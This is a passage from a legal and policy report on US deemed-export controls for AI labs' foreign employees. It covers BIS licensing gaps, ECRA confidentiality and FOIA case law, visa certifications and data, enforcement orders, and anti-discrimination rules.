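Other files are missing because the law does not require them. An employer that uses a license exception sends BIS no application, so no official reads the employee's résumé and no other department comments. For example, the encryption exception in BIS's archived guidance excludes employees from Country Group E:1, a short list of countries that the US government considers supporters of terrorism. If a company hired a Chinese and an Iranian engineer for the same encryption project, BIS might have a license file on the Iranian engineer but not the Chinese one.

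For goods, the government can measure how much companies use license exceptions. BIS calculated from Census Bureau shipment data that companies exported $18.2 billion of items under license exceptions and $8.5 billion under licenses in fiscal year 2023. There is no similar figure for deemed exports because companies don't file customs declarations for them. An employer must keep records showing why it could use an exception, but BIS would normally see them only if it asked.

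The largest gap for AI companies comes from an exemption that took effect in October 2022 and covers deemed exports of most advanced chip technology. A year later, the inspector general warned BIS that the exemption could let this technology reach China's military.

BIS officials replied that the country gained more from foreign talent than it risked from Chinese employees unlawfully passing on technology. Most of the public comments BIS then received supported the exemption. Companies feared that if licenses were required, they would find it harder to recruit specialists and would have to take experienced employees off their projects.

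The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General did not dispute the policy, but asked what BIS was doing about the risk. In a random sample of 76 approved applications for exports to China, drawn from 17,801 over five years, the office found none that BIS had approved contrary to the regulations. It was concerned about the releases that BIS never reviews. BIS said that companies limit access to their technology, vet their employees and have them sign nondisclosure agreements, but senior BIS officials admitted that they had no program to assess whether these measures worked.

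BIS at first declined to draw up a plan to reduce the risk. In August 2024 it accepted the inspector general's recommendation to act and said it would do more outreach to the companies concerned. Outreach can explain the rules, but it does not give BIS a list of the Chinese citizens who have received the technology.

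## Who may see licensing records

If BIS licensed the chip engineer, an outsider might ask BIS for his file. Anyone, including reporters, rival companies and foreign citizens, may request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). But BIS would refuse to release the engineer's file, and a court would almost certainly uphold the refusal.

### The confidentiality clause

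BIS would rely on section 1761(h) of ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4820(h)). The clause generally lets BIS withhold information it obtains under ECRA only as far as a statute permits. But under a very broad exception, officials must withhold information "submitted or obtained in connection with" a license application, a recordkeeping or reporting requirement, an enforcement activity or other operations under the act.

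"Submitted" covers everything the lab sends to BIS, such as the engineer's résumé. "Obtained" also covers what BIS gets from other sources, such as the results of an FBI records check. "In connection with" extends the protection beyond the application form to related papers and messages.

The clause also covers reporting requirements, so it protects the reports that companies file under BIS's general order on gate-all-around transistors. An outsider who asked about employees covered by that order, who have no individual licenses, would get the same refusal.

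The clause includes a list of examples:

| Information the clause lists | What this could mean for the chip engineer |
|---|---|
| License applications, licenses and other authorizations | The lab's letter of explanation, and the license with its conditions |
| Requests for a classification or advisory opinion, and BIS's responses | The lab's question about whether its chip designs fall under 3E905 |
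| License determinations and related information | The Defense Department's recommendation on his application |
| Information and evidence from investigations | BIS's inquiry into whether the lab showed him designs too early |
| Information connected with international agreements | An allied government's report about his former employer |

BIS still publishes some of its advisory opinions, including those on cloud computing.

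The Secretary of Commerce can release protected information after determining that its release is in the national interest. The clause granting this power doesn't define the national interest or give outsiders a procedure for requesting a determination. The Secretary could publish a whole file or only some facts from it. Without such a determination, BIS officials may not release the information even if they see no harm in it.

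### Congress and federal auditors

The clause does not let BIS keep information from Congress or the Government Accountability Office (GAO). BIS must give license files to a congressional committee with jurisdiction over export controls if the committee's chair or most senior minority-party member asks for them. The minority party can therefore get a file without the majority's agreement. Other members of Congress have no such right on their own.

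A committee and its members must keep information that a company submitted in confidence confidential unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. GAO staff may not disclose confidential information, or anything that identifies an individual, except to Congress. In its 2011 audit, for example, GAO published only statistics about license holders.

BIS can also share licensing information within the executive branch, and the Commerce Department's inspector general examined individual applications for the 2024 audit. So a fair number of people in Washington could read the chip engineer's file, but few of them could lawfully disclose its contents to the public.

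The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, enacted in August 2025, requires the Commerce Department to report some license applications to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee every year, without waiting for a request. The reports cover applications involving organizations that are on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users and that are located or do business in arms-embargoed countries such as China. They state, for each application, who applied, what the item was, who would receive it and what BIS decided. The act keeps these details from the public under ECRA's confidentiality clause.

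The reports will include few deemed exports. ECRA counts them as exports, so the act does not exclude them as such, but the reports cover only applications in which the recipient is a listed organization. The chip engineer is an individual who works for an American lab, and his Chinese citizenship would not bring his application into the report.

The most likely exception is someone who still works for a listed organization, such as a researcher on leave from a Chinese university on the Entity List. BIS treats a release to that researcher as a release to the university, so the application probably belongs in the report. Congress would then receive details about a visiting researcher but not about permanent staff who work with the same technology every day.

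### How Exemption 3 works

FOIA requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute makes confidential. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion about withholding, or set particular criteria for withholding or identify particular types of information to withhold. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also specifically cite Exemption 3, as ECRA's clause does.

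Exemption 3 makes a refusal much easier to defend. The agency has to show that a qualifying statute exists and that the information falls within it, whereas under most other exemptions it has to explain what harm releasing particular information would cause. Congress has already decided that the information should stay secret, so a court does not weigh the public's interest in a particular file against the company's.

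The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists ECRA's clause, along with statutes that protect certain visa records and the State Department's arms-export licensing information. Someone who could not get the engineer's license file would therefore be unlikely to get the State Department's records of how it vetted him for a visa.

### The first court cases

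The courts did not always accept that export records were secret. In the 1970s the American Jewish Congress asked for the reports that American exporters had filed with the Commerce Department about requests to join the Arab boycott of Israel. Commerce relied on a confidentiality clause in the Export Administration Act of 1969, a predecessor of ECRA, to withhold them.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against Commerce in *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (1978). Judge Rogers later explained in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003) that the clause was too broad for Exemption 3 because it referred only to "information obtained" under the act and did not identify any particular type of information that needed protection. Congress had narrowed the exemption in 1976 to stop agencies from deciding for themselves what to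 withhold from the public.

Congress responded the next year with the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required Commerce to withhold information obtained to consider license applications, or "concerning" them, unless release was in the national interest. By singling out license applications, Congress gave the courts the specific category that had been missing in *Kreps*.

Richard Lessner tested the new clause in 1985 by asking Commerce for only the names of American companies and individuals licensed to export to the Soviet Union. Commerce refused, arguing that competitors could combine the names with other available information to learn about the license holders' businesses.

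In *Richard Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987), the Ninth Circuit upheld Commerce's refusal to release licensing records. Lessner argued that the terms "national interest" and "concerning" were too vague and left the decision to Commerce. The judges answered that Congress had made secrecy the rule and allowed only limited discretion to depart from it. They also found the category of protected information narrow enough, since Commerce collected other information under the act, such as reports about boycotts.

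Lessner also pointed out that the clause mentioned license *applications*, not licenses. The judges replied that every license holder had once been an applicant, so a list of license holders was part of the list of applicants. Members of Congress had also used the two terms interchangeably in debate. ECRA now explicitly lists licenses among the information it protects.

*Lessner* is the closest precedent on requests to learn which employees have licenses. A licensed company's name can be confidential even apart from the rest of its file, and the same reasoning applies to a foreign engineer's name.

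### When the law had expired

The 1979 act was temporary, and Congress repeatedly let it expire. Each time, the president declared a national emergency and kept the export rules in force under another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). But IEEPA does not mention confidential license applications. In the next cases, courts had to decide whether records can be "exempted from disclosure by statute" when the relevant statute has expired.

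Times Publishing, a Florida newspaper company, requested export-licensing information in 1999, five years into one of these gaps. A federal district court ruled for the company, finding that the act had lapsed and that an executive order is not a statute. In November 2000, while Commerce's appeal was pending, Congress moved the act's expiry date from 1994 to August 2001.

The Eleventh Circuit then reversed that decision in *Times Publishing Co. v. United States Department of Commerce* (2001). The judges held that the purpose of Exemption 3 is to leave decisions about secrecy to Congress, and that Congress had made its decision clear by renewing the confidentiality clause each time it renewed the act and by authorizing the president to keep the system going between renewals. They thought that releasing the records despite Congress's clear intent would be too technical a reading of the law.

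The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control also made its request in 1999 but wanted much more detail than Lessner had. It asked for records showing the applicant, recipient, intended use and each reviewing agency's recommendation for every application since 1995 to export dual-use goods to China, India, Israel, Pakistan or Russia. Commerce sent totals for each country and withheld the rest.

The D.C. Circuit upheld this in 2003 by two votes to one. Rogers wrote for the majority that Congress had included a confidentiality clause in every version of the export act since 1949. She also cited a House committee report on IEEPA, which showed that Congress expected presidents to use IEEPA to continue the export regulations when the act lapsed. Those regulations included the confidentiality rule. The majority concluded that Congress had never intended the secrecy to lapse with the act.

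Judge Randolph dissented. He agreed that the clause would qualify under Exemption 3 if it were still law, but it had expired, and he argued that Congress's past intentions could not replace a statute. He noted that IEEPA does not mention the export act, and that the committee report referred to continuing regulations, not to keeping applications secret. He also argued that a president could not revive an expired law by executive order.

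Randolph had the better argument on the text, since Exemption 3 requires a statute. The majority had a good practical point, because companies had submitted applications during the gap believing Commerce would keep them confidential. The law of November 2000 also supported the majority, although its sponsor, Representative Benjamin Gilman, had said he was unsure whether it protected records from the gap.

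The act expired for the last time in August 2001. The dispute resumed in 2012, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked BIS for applications to export equipment for secretly intercepting communications. BIS replied that it had processed 45 applications since 2006, approving 24 and denying none, but it withheld the applications.

In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Commerce* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted Randolph's view. Judge Thelton Henderson distinguished the two earlier cases because Congress had revived the act while they were pending but had passed no such law since 2001. He ordered BIS to reprocess the request without using Exemption 3 and to explain each remaining refusal in detail.

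Congress intervened again in December 2014, while Commerce's appeal was pending. In a law mainly about transferring naval vessels, it declared that the confidentiality clause had been in effect since August 2001 and was an Exemption 3 statute. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2015), the Ninth Circuit therefore vacated Henderson's ruling and returned the case to the lower court. EFF argued that the new law did not apply to its earlier request, but the appeals court did not decide that question.

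Requesters won in 1978, 2000 and 2013, and each time Congress changed the law within about a year and a half. In 2018 it replaced the 1979 act with ECRA, which has no expiry date. Requesters can no longer use the argument that worked for Times Publishing and EFF in the lower courts to seek records that BIS obtains under ECRA.

### The 2025 ruling

More recently, a federal judge in Washington criticized BIS for reading ECRA's clause too broadly. The case, *Husch Blackwell LLP v. Department of Commerce*, concerned a decision to put a company on the Entity List, not license applications.

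BIS added the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and its Japanese subsidiary to the Entity List in December 2022. The interagency End-User Review Committee decides on such additions. The law firm Husch Blackwell made its requests for the final proposals behind the decision on September 27, 2023, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*. The firm represented YMTC, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025).

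BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld them all. It later released ten pages in full and 124 in part, then another seven. It withheld the rest under Exemption 1, which protects classified information, and Exemption 3.

In October 2025, Judge John Bates found both explanations inadequate. BIS had said that some records were top secret and that releasing them would gravely damage national security, but it had not explained how. On Exemption 3, BIS argued that the ECRA clause covered the committee's work on the Entity List and anything derived from information the committee received. He thought this was "too expansive a view" of what ECRA protects.

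Bates accepted that the clause's list of protected information was incomplete, but held that anything else had to come from an operation or activity similar to those on the list. BIS also had to show that someone had submitted or obtained the information, and Bates could not tell whether this was true of the withheld memos. He noted that ECRA calls for a transparent export control system and that Congress had once rejected Commerce's request to make all information under an earlier export law confidential.

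The October ruling did not require BIS to release any of the remaining pages. Bates denied both sides' motions for judgment and declined to read the documents himself at that stage, so BIS had another chance to justify withholding them.

FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that BIS succeeded on its second attempt, when the court ruled for the government on both exemptions on April 7, 2026. This time, BIS had explained how the records could reveal the targets of foreign intelligence collection and the bureau's own enforcement priorities. The court also rejected Husch Blackwell's reading of the clause and accepted that ECRA protected the records.

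Husch Blackwell had 60 days to appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice cites the April decision in its July list without noting an appeal, though such a list might not mention a pending one.

Even the October reasoning would not have helped someone seeking a license file. Bates asked whether other BIS activities were similar to those on ECRA's list, but license applications and licenses are on the list itself. BIS can also easily meet the requirement that the information be "submitted or obtained," because the lab submits the application.

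The reasoning could matter more for records that BIS writes on its own initiative, such as general guidance to licensing officers or is-informed letters. BIS sends an is-informed letter without an application, so a requester could argue that nobody submitted or obtained it. BIS would probably answer that the letter concerns licensing and reflects information it received from others. The October ruling made the requester's argument more plausible, but the April ruling weakened it.

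The April decision also makes partial releases harder to get. FOIA normally requires an agency to remove the confidential parts of a record and release the rest. But the court held that, since Congress amended FOIA in 2016, agencies do not have to do this for records they properly withhold under Exemption 3. Under that view, BIS could withhold an engineer's entire license instead of blacking out his name and releasing the conditions. Other judges do not have to follow the decision, and the court found that BIS had adequately tried to separate the material anyway.

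### The case for secrecy

Congress mainly wanted to protect companies from competitors, according to the Ninth Circuit in *Lessner*. A company's name may reveal little by itself, but a rival could combine it with published figures on the type or value of goods to work out what the company was selling. Senator Orrin Hatch, who proposed most of the final wording, told the Senate that, of all export records, exporters worried most about competitors seeing license applications.

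A deemed-export file is more likely to reveal a company's plans than its customers. If a rival learned that an AI lab had a license for 3E905 technology, it could infer that the lab was working on a chip with the newest transistors. The letter of explanation might also name the manufacturer and describe the foreign engineer's part in the design.

FOIA's Exemption 4 already protects trade secrets and confidential business information, but an agency has to justify using it for each piece of information. Congress chose a simple rule for license applications to avoid disputes over these justifications. In EFF's case, for example, BIS relied on Exemption 4 as a fallback, arguing that competitors could use the applications to identify customers and undercut prices. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this argument too general and wanted information about the market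 for each type of technology.

BIS also argued that companies would be less candid if the public could read their applications. Henderson was not convinced, because exporters must apply, and BIS can ask for more information or deny an incomplete application. This is a good answer when a company knows it needs a license and BIS knows what to ask. It is weaker for deemed exports, where the employer usually decides by itself whether a release needs a license and BIS may never find out that it happened. If applications could become public, some employers might take doubtful cases less seriously or keep the foreign national off the project.

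The privacy argument for keeping records confidential is stronger for deemed exports than for most exports of goods. A foreign engineer's file contains his passport, his employment and military history, and possibly information about his family. If it became public, he could face harassment, or pressure from a foreign government that wanted the technology. He also has less control over the file than his employer, which wrote most of it.

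Even without ECRA's clause, BIS could probably withhold these details under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy. FOIA Advisor describes a March 2026 case in which a court let a federal health agency withhold the names of 35 employees in an office whose staff had received threatening messages. The agency did release the names of the director and deputy director. Privacy is therefore a good reason to withhold names and personal papers, but not everything about a license.

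### The case for openness

License applications show how the government uses its power over exports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wanted to know whether officials were helping American companies sell surveillance equipment to countries with poor human rights records. The Bureau of Industry and Security had told EFF that it denied no applications in six years, but nobody outside the government could judge those decisions without seeing the applications.

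Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to notice weaknesses in the licensing system, such as the years when Commerce did not monitor license conditions. Federal auditors revealed that gap, but they review the system only occasionally and cannot force Commerce to follow their advice. More regular public information might have made their recommendations harder to ignore.

In the 1979 congressional debate, Representative Dan Quayle proposed a compromise that would have kept licensing records secret for six months and then released the type of goods or technology, the country, the quantity and the intended use. Names and prices would have remained confidential. The House chose a more protective amendment instead.

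A similar rule would suit deemed exports fairly well. BIS could publish yearly license counts by ECCN and country of citizenship, without naming employers or employees. This would help outsiders see, for instance, how often BIS approves releases of advanced chip technology to Chinese citizens. If only one or two companies worked with a technology, even a total could reveal something about them, but BIS could combine small categories.

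The arguments for secrecy are convincing for names, personal papers and project descriptions, but much weaker for totals. ECRA does not seem to prevent BIS from publishing totals, since BIS already publishes some licensing statistics and gave numbers instead of files to both EFF and the Wisconsin Project. A requester could ask for the number of deemed-export licenses under a particular ECCN. BIS might object if the count required new analysis, because FOIA does not require agencies to create records, but this request has a much better chance than one for a named engineer's file.

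### May a company publish its own license?

ECRA's confidentiality clause limits what officials, congressional committees and GAO may disclose, but it does not stop a company from publishing its own license. FOIA does not apply to private companies' records, so an outsider cannot use it to demand the company's copy.

This reading fits the purpose of the clause, which Congress wrote to protect companies that had to give the government sensitive information. A company does not need protection from its own decision to publish. In EFF's case, Henderson saw nothing unusual in a license applicant disclosing information from its application, and noted that the information would then no longer be confidential under Exemption 4. Anthropic likewise made the June 2026 order public on the day it arrived.

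A company would have other reasons for caution. Privacy laws or an employment contract may restrict what it publishes about a foreign employee, so it would be wise to get the employee's consent and remove personal details. A chip manufacturer that shared confidential designs with an AI lab may have made the lab promise not to reveal the project. BIS can also attach special conditions to a license, and the company would have to check that none of them limits publicity.

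These obstacles would not normally prevent a lab from publishing general facts, such as how many deemed-export licenses it holds and which types of technology they cover. The lab could also let an independent auditor read the full files under a confidentiality agreement. If the auditor were a foreign person, the lab would first have to make sure the files contained no controlled technology.

The engineer could also tell people about his license if his contract with the lab allows it, but he may have trouble getting BIS's file about himself. The Privacy Act, which lets people see many federal records about themselves, generally covers only US citizens and permanent residents. Permanent residents do not need deemed-export licenses, so the act mostly doesn't cover the people who do.

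Outsiders would have difficulty checking what a company published. BIS could still withhold its own copy, because Exemption 3 depends on the type of information, not on whether someone else has revealed it. If a lab released three licenses and withheld a fourth, a FOIA request to BIS would probably not reveal the omission. The Secretary of Commerce could confirm the full number after determining that doing so was in the national interest, and a congressional committee could check it privately.

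## Public traces outside the license files

An outsider who cannot get the chip engineer's license file may still find traces of him in other government records. If the lab sponsors him for a work visa, it must tell the immigration service whether it needs an export license for him. For the most common work visa, it also files a form with the Labor Department, which publishes data from those forms. If the lab shows him controlled technology without a license, BIS may eventually publish an order describing the violation.

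### The certification on the visa petition

Employers use Form I-129, the Petition for a Nonimmigrant Worker, to ask U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for permission to employ someone on a temporary work visa. Part 6 of the form, which covers export controls, became mandatory on February 20, 2011, according to a fact sheet from BIS and DDTC, the State Department office that licenses arms exports.

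Federal auditors had pressed for a measure like Part 6 since 2002. In fiscal years 2004 to 2009, about 361,000 people already in the United States applied to change to H-1B status. GAO found that Commerce did not screen these applications for jobs that might need a deemed-export license. USCIS added Part 6 partly to make such screening easier.

In Part 6 the employer certifies that it has reviewed both the EAR and the State Department's ITAR, and then ticks one of two boxes:

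- **Box 1:** "A license is not required" from Commerce or State to release the employer's technology to this worker.
- **Box 2:** A license is required, and the employer "will prevent access" to the controlled technology until it has the license or another authorization.

Part 6 has no field for what the technology is, how the employer classified it or which department's license it needs. The lab would normally tick Box 2 for a Chinese engineer who will work on gate-all-around transistors. It would probably tick Box 1 for a Chinese colleague who will handle the weights of its best model, because those weights are now EAR99. It would also tick Box 1 for a Chinese accountant. Box 1 can therefore cover both employees with no technical access and employees who handle the lab's most valuable asset.

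Box 2 is more informative, but it doesn't show that the lab applied for a license or that BIS granted one. The engineer may have started work on something else while the lab waited.

The certification also misses many foreign employees, because it covers only four visa classes. The Labor Department's data cover a different set.

| Status | Who it is for | Part 6 answer? | In the Labor Department's data? |
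|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Workers in specialty occupations, such as engineers | Yes | Yes |
| H-1B1 | Similar workers from Chile and Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| L-1 | Staff transferred from a company's office abroad | Yes | No |
| O-1A | People with extraordinary ability, for example in science | Yes | No |
| E-3 | Specialty workers from Australia | No | Yes |
| F-1 | Students, including recent graduates in temporary jobs | No | No |
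| J-1 | Visiting scholars and other exchange visitors | No | No |

The gap for students matters at AI labs because they hire many people straight from graduate school. Someone with a technical degree from an American university can often work for up to three years on student status. The lab needs the same export licenses for that person as for anyone else from the same country, but it does not have to make the Part 6 certification until it petitions for one of the four visas.

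### How reliable the answers are

An employer fills in Part 6 before the person starts the job, or at least before the new visa status begins. In March 2011, BIS official Bernie Kritzer took questions about the form on a public call. He advised employers who did not yet know what a worker would see to make their best educated determination and explain it elsewhere on the form, according to the *Telecon Recap*, a summary by the CIS Ombudsman, the office that handles complaints about USCIS.

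The answer on a petition can also go out of date. Suppose Anthropic had petitioned for a British engineer in 2025 and ticked Box 1 to indicate that no license was required. For 18 days in June 2026, the company needed a license to release its two newest models to her, but Box 1 would still have been ticked on her petition.

If a consulting firm sponsors a programmer and places him at an AI lab, the public record of him would be under the consulting firm's name. The firm also signs the certification, although the lab decides what to show him. Kritzer said that whoever releases the technology must obtain the license, but that the petitioner, here the consulting firm, still has to look into whether one is needed.

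Even an employer's assessment may rest on one person's judgment. The University of Arizona's *I-129 Export Control Checklist* (2025) has the foreign employee's supervisor review the regulations, answer a series of questions and sign. A supervisor knows more than a lawyer about what the employee will work on, but may know much less about export classifications.

USCIS does little to check employers' answers in Part 6. In 2011, the CIS Ombudsman understood that the agency would write to employers that left Part 6 blank, but would not ask follow-up questions about the boxes employers ticked. Whether Commerce would receive the answers was still under discussion. GAO later reported that Commerce had taken steps to use immigration data in its enforcement screening, but did not say whether the data included Part 6 answers.

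The certification still gives employers a reason to be careful. Enforcement officials told GAO that it would rarely prove a company had willfully broken the rule but could support a charge of making a false statement. They also thought that having to sign it would make employers check.

### Has anyone released or audited the answers?

There is little sign that USCIS has ever released them. The fullest public data on visa petitions come from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit against the Department of Homeland Security. Bloomberg News' *2024-h1b-immigration-data* covers every registration from fiscal years 2021 to 2024 for the H-1B lottery, which decides who may petition for a new visa. For registrations that led to a petition, it also gives details from the form.

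A copy of these records, Baselight's *H1B Visa Statistics*, has 56 columns, including the employer, the worker's nationality and country of birth, the job title, the workplace and the wage. No column is labeled as the export certification. Four have unexplained names such as "s1q1a", but these look like section and question numbers from another part of the form, so they probably don't contain the certification.

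The American Immigration Council's *FOIA Requests Seek Data About Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Adjudications* (2019) describes another, even larger request, for data from all I-129 petitions filed since October 2008. Its list of the information sought includes the employer, the worker's nationality and the job, but does not mention export controls. People who study immigration may have had no interest in Part 6.

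A request for the Part 6 answers would have a better legal position than a request to BIS for a license file. Employers submit the I-129 to USCIS under immigration law, so ECRA's confidentiality clause does not obviously cover it. The government could argue that Part 6 is protected as information about export compliance, and the April 2026 ruling for BIS might encourage it to try. But Bloomberg obtained a great deal of information from the same form, and the number of Box 2 answers by employer would not reveal any individual's name or any technology.

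The practical obstacle may be larger, because USCIS could not track the answers electronically when GAO finished its audit in 2011. If that is still true, officials would have to pull individual petitions to count the answers, and they could object that FOIA does not require them to create a new record.

GAO's audit came too early to test the certification, which took effect the same month. GAO wanted Commerce to examine a sample of H-1B jobs, which would have tested it, but Commerce never did. So nobody outside the government can say how often employers tick the wrong box.

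### Labor Department data on visa jobs

Before an employer petitions for an H-1B worker, it must file a Labor Condition Application (LCA) describing the job and promising to pay at least a set wage. The Labor Department publishes a file every quarter with one row per application, including the employer's name. Reporters use these files to follow hiring at AI companies.

The department certified 59 applications from Anthropic in January to March 2026, up from 10 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Today (2026), which cites an analysis by Business Insider. Certified applications rose from 20 to 63 for OpenAI and from 641 to 765 for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips AI labs use. Google, Amazon and Microsoft cut their filings significantly over the same period.

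The Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026) reports 113,292 certified applications nationwide for that quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for about 0.1 percent of them.

These figures don't show how many people arrived at the labs. One application can cover several positions, and employers requested about 844,000 positions in some 427,000 applications in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026. A certified application also may not lead to a visa. AI Analytics, a data site, gives the example of an employer that files 1,000 applications and wins 200 places in the visa lottery. The Labor Department's file would show 1,000 certified applications, but USCIS would approve only 200 visas.

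Certification also provides very little information about the worker. The department was checking the terms of the job, and it denied 2,557 of the roughly 437,000 applications it processed in those nine months, or 0.6 percent. The application does not give the worker's name or nationality, although the visa class sometimes reveals the nationality. H-1B1 applications are for citizens of Chile or Singapore, and E-3 applications are for Australians.

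It also doesn't show what the person will see. NFAP's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026), a policy brief, found that 60 percent of the applications certified for five large technology companies in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2025 were for software developers, against 23 percent of positions for all employers. At an AI lab, the data would not distinguish a software developer who builds the billing page from one who writes the code that loads the weights of an unreleased model.

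The rise at Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore good evidence that they wanted to hire more foreign workers, but it is not evidence that more foreign nationals could access their models. A lab could double its foreign staff while restricting its weights to fewer people, or give an existing foreign employee access to the weights without filing anything.

Costs and immigration policy also affect the numbers. The increase came while the Trump administration was charging $100,000 for certain H-1B petitions, a fee that a federal judge struck down in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). When Amazon files fewer applications under such a fee, it may be hiring people who already have visas, or hiring abroad.

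USCIS approvals come closer to a count of actual employees. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries at Anthropic for fiscal years 2021 to 2026. This is not the number of foreign persons on its staff, because some of the 219 may have left or received green cards, and the figure excludes students and people with O-1A or L-1 visas.

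The lottery data that Bloomberg News obtained are the most useful of these records for studying nationality. An outsider could use them to list a lab's petitions for Chinese citizens by job title and workplace. They also include country of birth, which BIS decided not to use for its license requirement, so they would identify a Canadian citizen born in China. But the data stop at fiscal year 2024, before most of the recent growth. They also cover only people entering the lottery, so they would generally miss an engineer who already had an H-1B at Google and moved to Anthropic.

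### Enforcement orders

An enforcement order describes a release of technology that took place, rather than the intended job described in a visa petition. The order can give the technology, the person's nationality and what the company did wrong, all of which BIS would refuse to disclose from a license file.

An article on JD Supra summarizes one example, the case of Intevac, a company in Santa Clara, California. In 2007 Intevac let a Russian employee see technology controlled under ECCN 3E001 without a license, including drawings and blueprints for parts and technology for developing and producing them. After discovering the problem, the company applied for a license but failed to stop further releases while BIS considered the application. Intevac paid a civil penalty of $115,000, which BIS kept down because the company had reported itself and cooperated.

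The case also shows that license files can mislead readers about when access began. The Russian employee saw the technology before Intevac applied for a license and continued to see it afterwards. His file would have contained the application, and a reader might have assumed that he had no access until BIS decided.

GAO collected the cases that Commerce closed in fiscal years 2004 to 2009. Sixteen investigations of deemed exports ended in penalties, and Commerce fined 14 companies about $2.3 million in total for releases to nationals of 25 countries. GAO left out the companies' names and, in the public version, the countries, but it described the most serious cases:

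| Case | Who received the technology | What the company released | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intevac | A Russian national | Electronics technology (3E001) | $115,000 |
| Largest single fine, 2004 to 2009 | A national of a country GAO did not name | Technical data | $560,000 |
| Criminal cases, 2004 to 2009 | Nationals of the same unnamed country | Technology on the Commerce Control List | $517,000 in fines, and 20-year bans on exporting for one company and two individuals |

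Nationals of that country were involved in nine of the 16 cases, but this doesn't establish that they were more likely than others to receive technology unlawfully. More technologies need a license for some countries than for others, and investigators may look harder at releases to people from countries that worry them.

None of this is much evidence about AI. Intevac's releases happened 15 years before BIS began its current controls on advanced chips, and GAO does not identify the technologies in the other cases. BIS's big recent chip cases have concerned goods. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million over allegations that it and its Korean subsidiary had re-exported equipment to a restricted Chinese company (Mondaq, 2026). That is about 110 times what Commerce collected for deemed exports in the six years GAO studied.

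The JD Supra article also presents a case involving the German software company SAP as a deemed-export case. SAP paid more than $8 million after about 2,360 users in Iran gained access to cloud services based in the United States. But because the users were in Iran, the case involved no release to a foreign person in the United States. It also doesn't settle whether hosted access is an export, because US sanctions on Iran restrict services as well as goods and technology.

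An outsider who finds no order against an AI lab has learned very little. Most of what the lab shows its foreign staff needs no license, so the lab can give them wide access without a violation. If there was a violation, BIS has to find out about it, often from the company itself. The CIS Ombudsman notes that a self-disclosure can lead to as little as a warning letter, which the public may never see. Officials also told GAO that there were few penalties partly because willful intent, which a criminal case requires, is hard to prove.

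### What employers may ask about nationality

To apply the deemed-export rule, an employer must know who is a foreign person and which country the rule treats them as coming from. But the Immigration and Nationality Act (INA) generally bars employers from basing hiring decisions on citizenship, immigration status or national origin, and companies have violated it while trying to comply with the export rule.

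The Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains how employers can obey both export-control and anti-discrimination laws. The export rules contain no hiring requirements, so an employer may not use them as a reason to limit a job to US citizens, or tell applicants that the rules require a particular citizenship. If a position involves export-controlled items, the employer may ask the worker for proof of citizenship or immigration status, and should explain that it is checking whether it needs authorization.

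A "US citizens only" policy also rests on a mistake about export law, because it excludes permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, who are not foreign persons under the EAR. The EAR define protected individuals using the definition in the anti-discrimination part of the INA.

The Department of Justice also wants employers to keep the export check separate from Form I-9, which every employer uses to record that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Workers may choose which documents to show for the I-9, and many choose ones that do not reveal their citizenship. An employer that demands a passport for the I-9 to avoid a second check may be breaking the law. The department advises employers to store the two sets of papers separately and not to write notes about export controls on the I-9.

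General Motors had combined the two checks, so it required newly hired non-citizens to produce specific documents they didn't need to prove they could work, according to the National Law Review. Under a settlement with the Justice Department, the company had to separate the processes, train its staff and stop making permanent residents show a foreign passport as a condition of employment. Hogan Lovells (2023), a law firm, reports that the department announced the action on April 18, 2023, the same day it first issued its guidance.

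The guidance complicates what Anthropic had to do in June 2026. Anthropic could not necessarily have identified which employees were foreign persons from its I-9 records, because a permanent resident and someone on a work visa can sometimes show similar documents. It would have known the status of people it had sponsored, but might have had to ask other employees about theirs. An order covering every foreign person was in force, so it had a clear export-control reason to ask.

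Labs have a weaker reason to ask workers about their nationality in ordinary times. The Department of Justice advises employers to run export checks only on workers whose jobs require working with export-controlled items. Its fact sheet does not discuss EAR99 technology. A lab could argue that it has to ask everyone who handles its weights, since releasing even EAR99 technology to a Cuban national may require a license. A cautious lawyer might prefer that the lab ask only the people who work on controlled chip designs.

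A lab that took the cautious view might have no complete list of its employees' nationalities. It could publish its own licenses but might not know how many of the people with access to its weights are foreign nationals.

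## What an outsider could infer from a license

An outsider might hope to use deemed-export licenses to learn who has clearance to handle a lab's most advanced technology. For the records to show this about a particular person, six things have to be true:

1. **BIS controls the technology.** This holds for some chip designs. It probably fails for model weights and most training code, which are EAR99.
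2. **The person's access amounts to a release.** It does if they receive the weights or read the code. It does not if they have a password they never use, and probably not if they only send the model prompts.
3. **No exclusion or exception applies.** One often does. Most releases of advanced chip technology inside the United States, for example, are exempt.
4. **The company applied.** It will have done so only if it knew the rule and classified its technology correctly, and nobody has measured how often companies do.
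5. **The file is current.** This is uncertain, because BIS relies on employers to report changes and some of them report wrongly.
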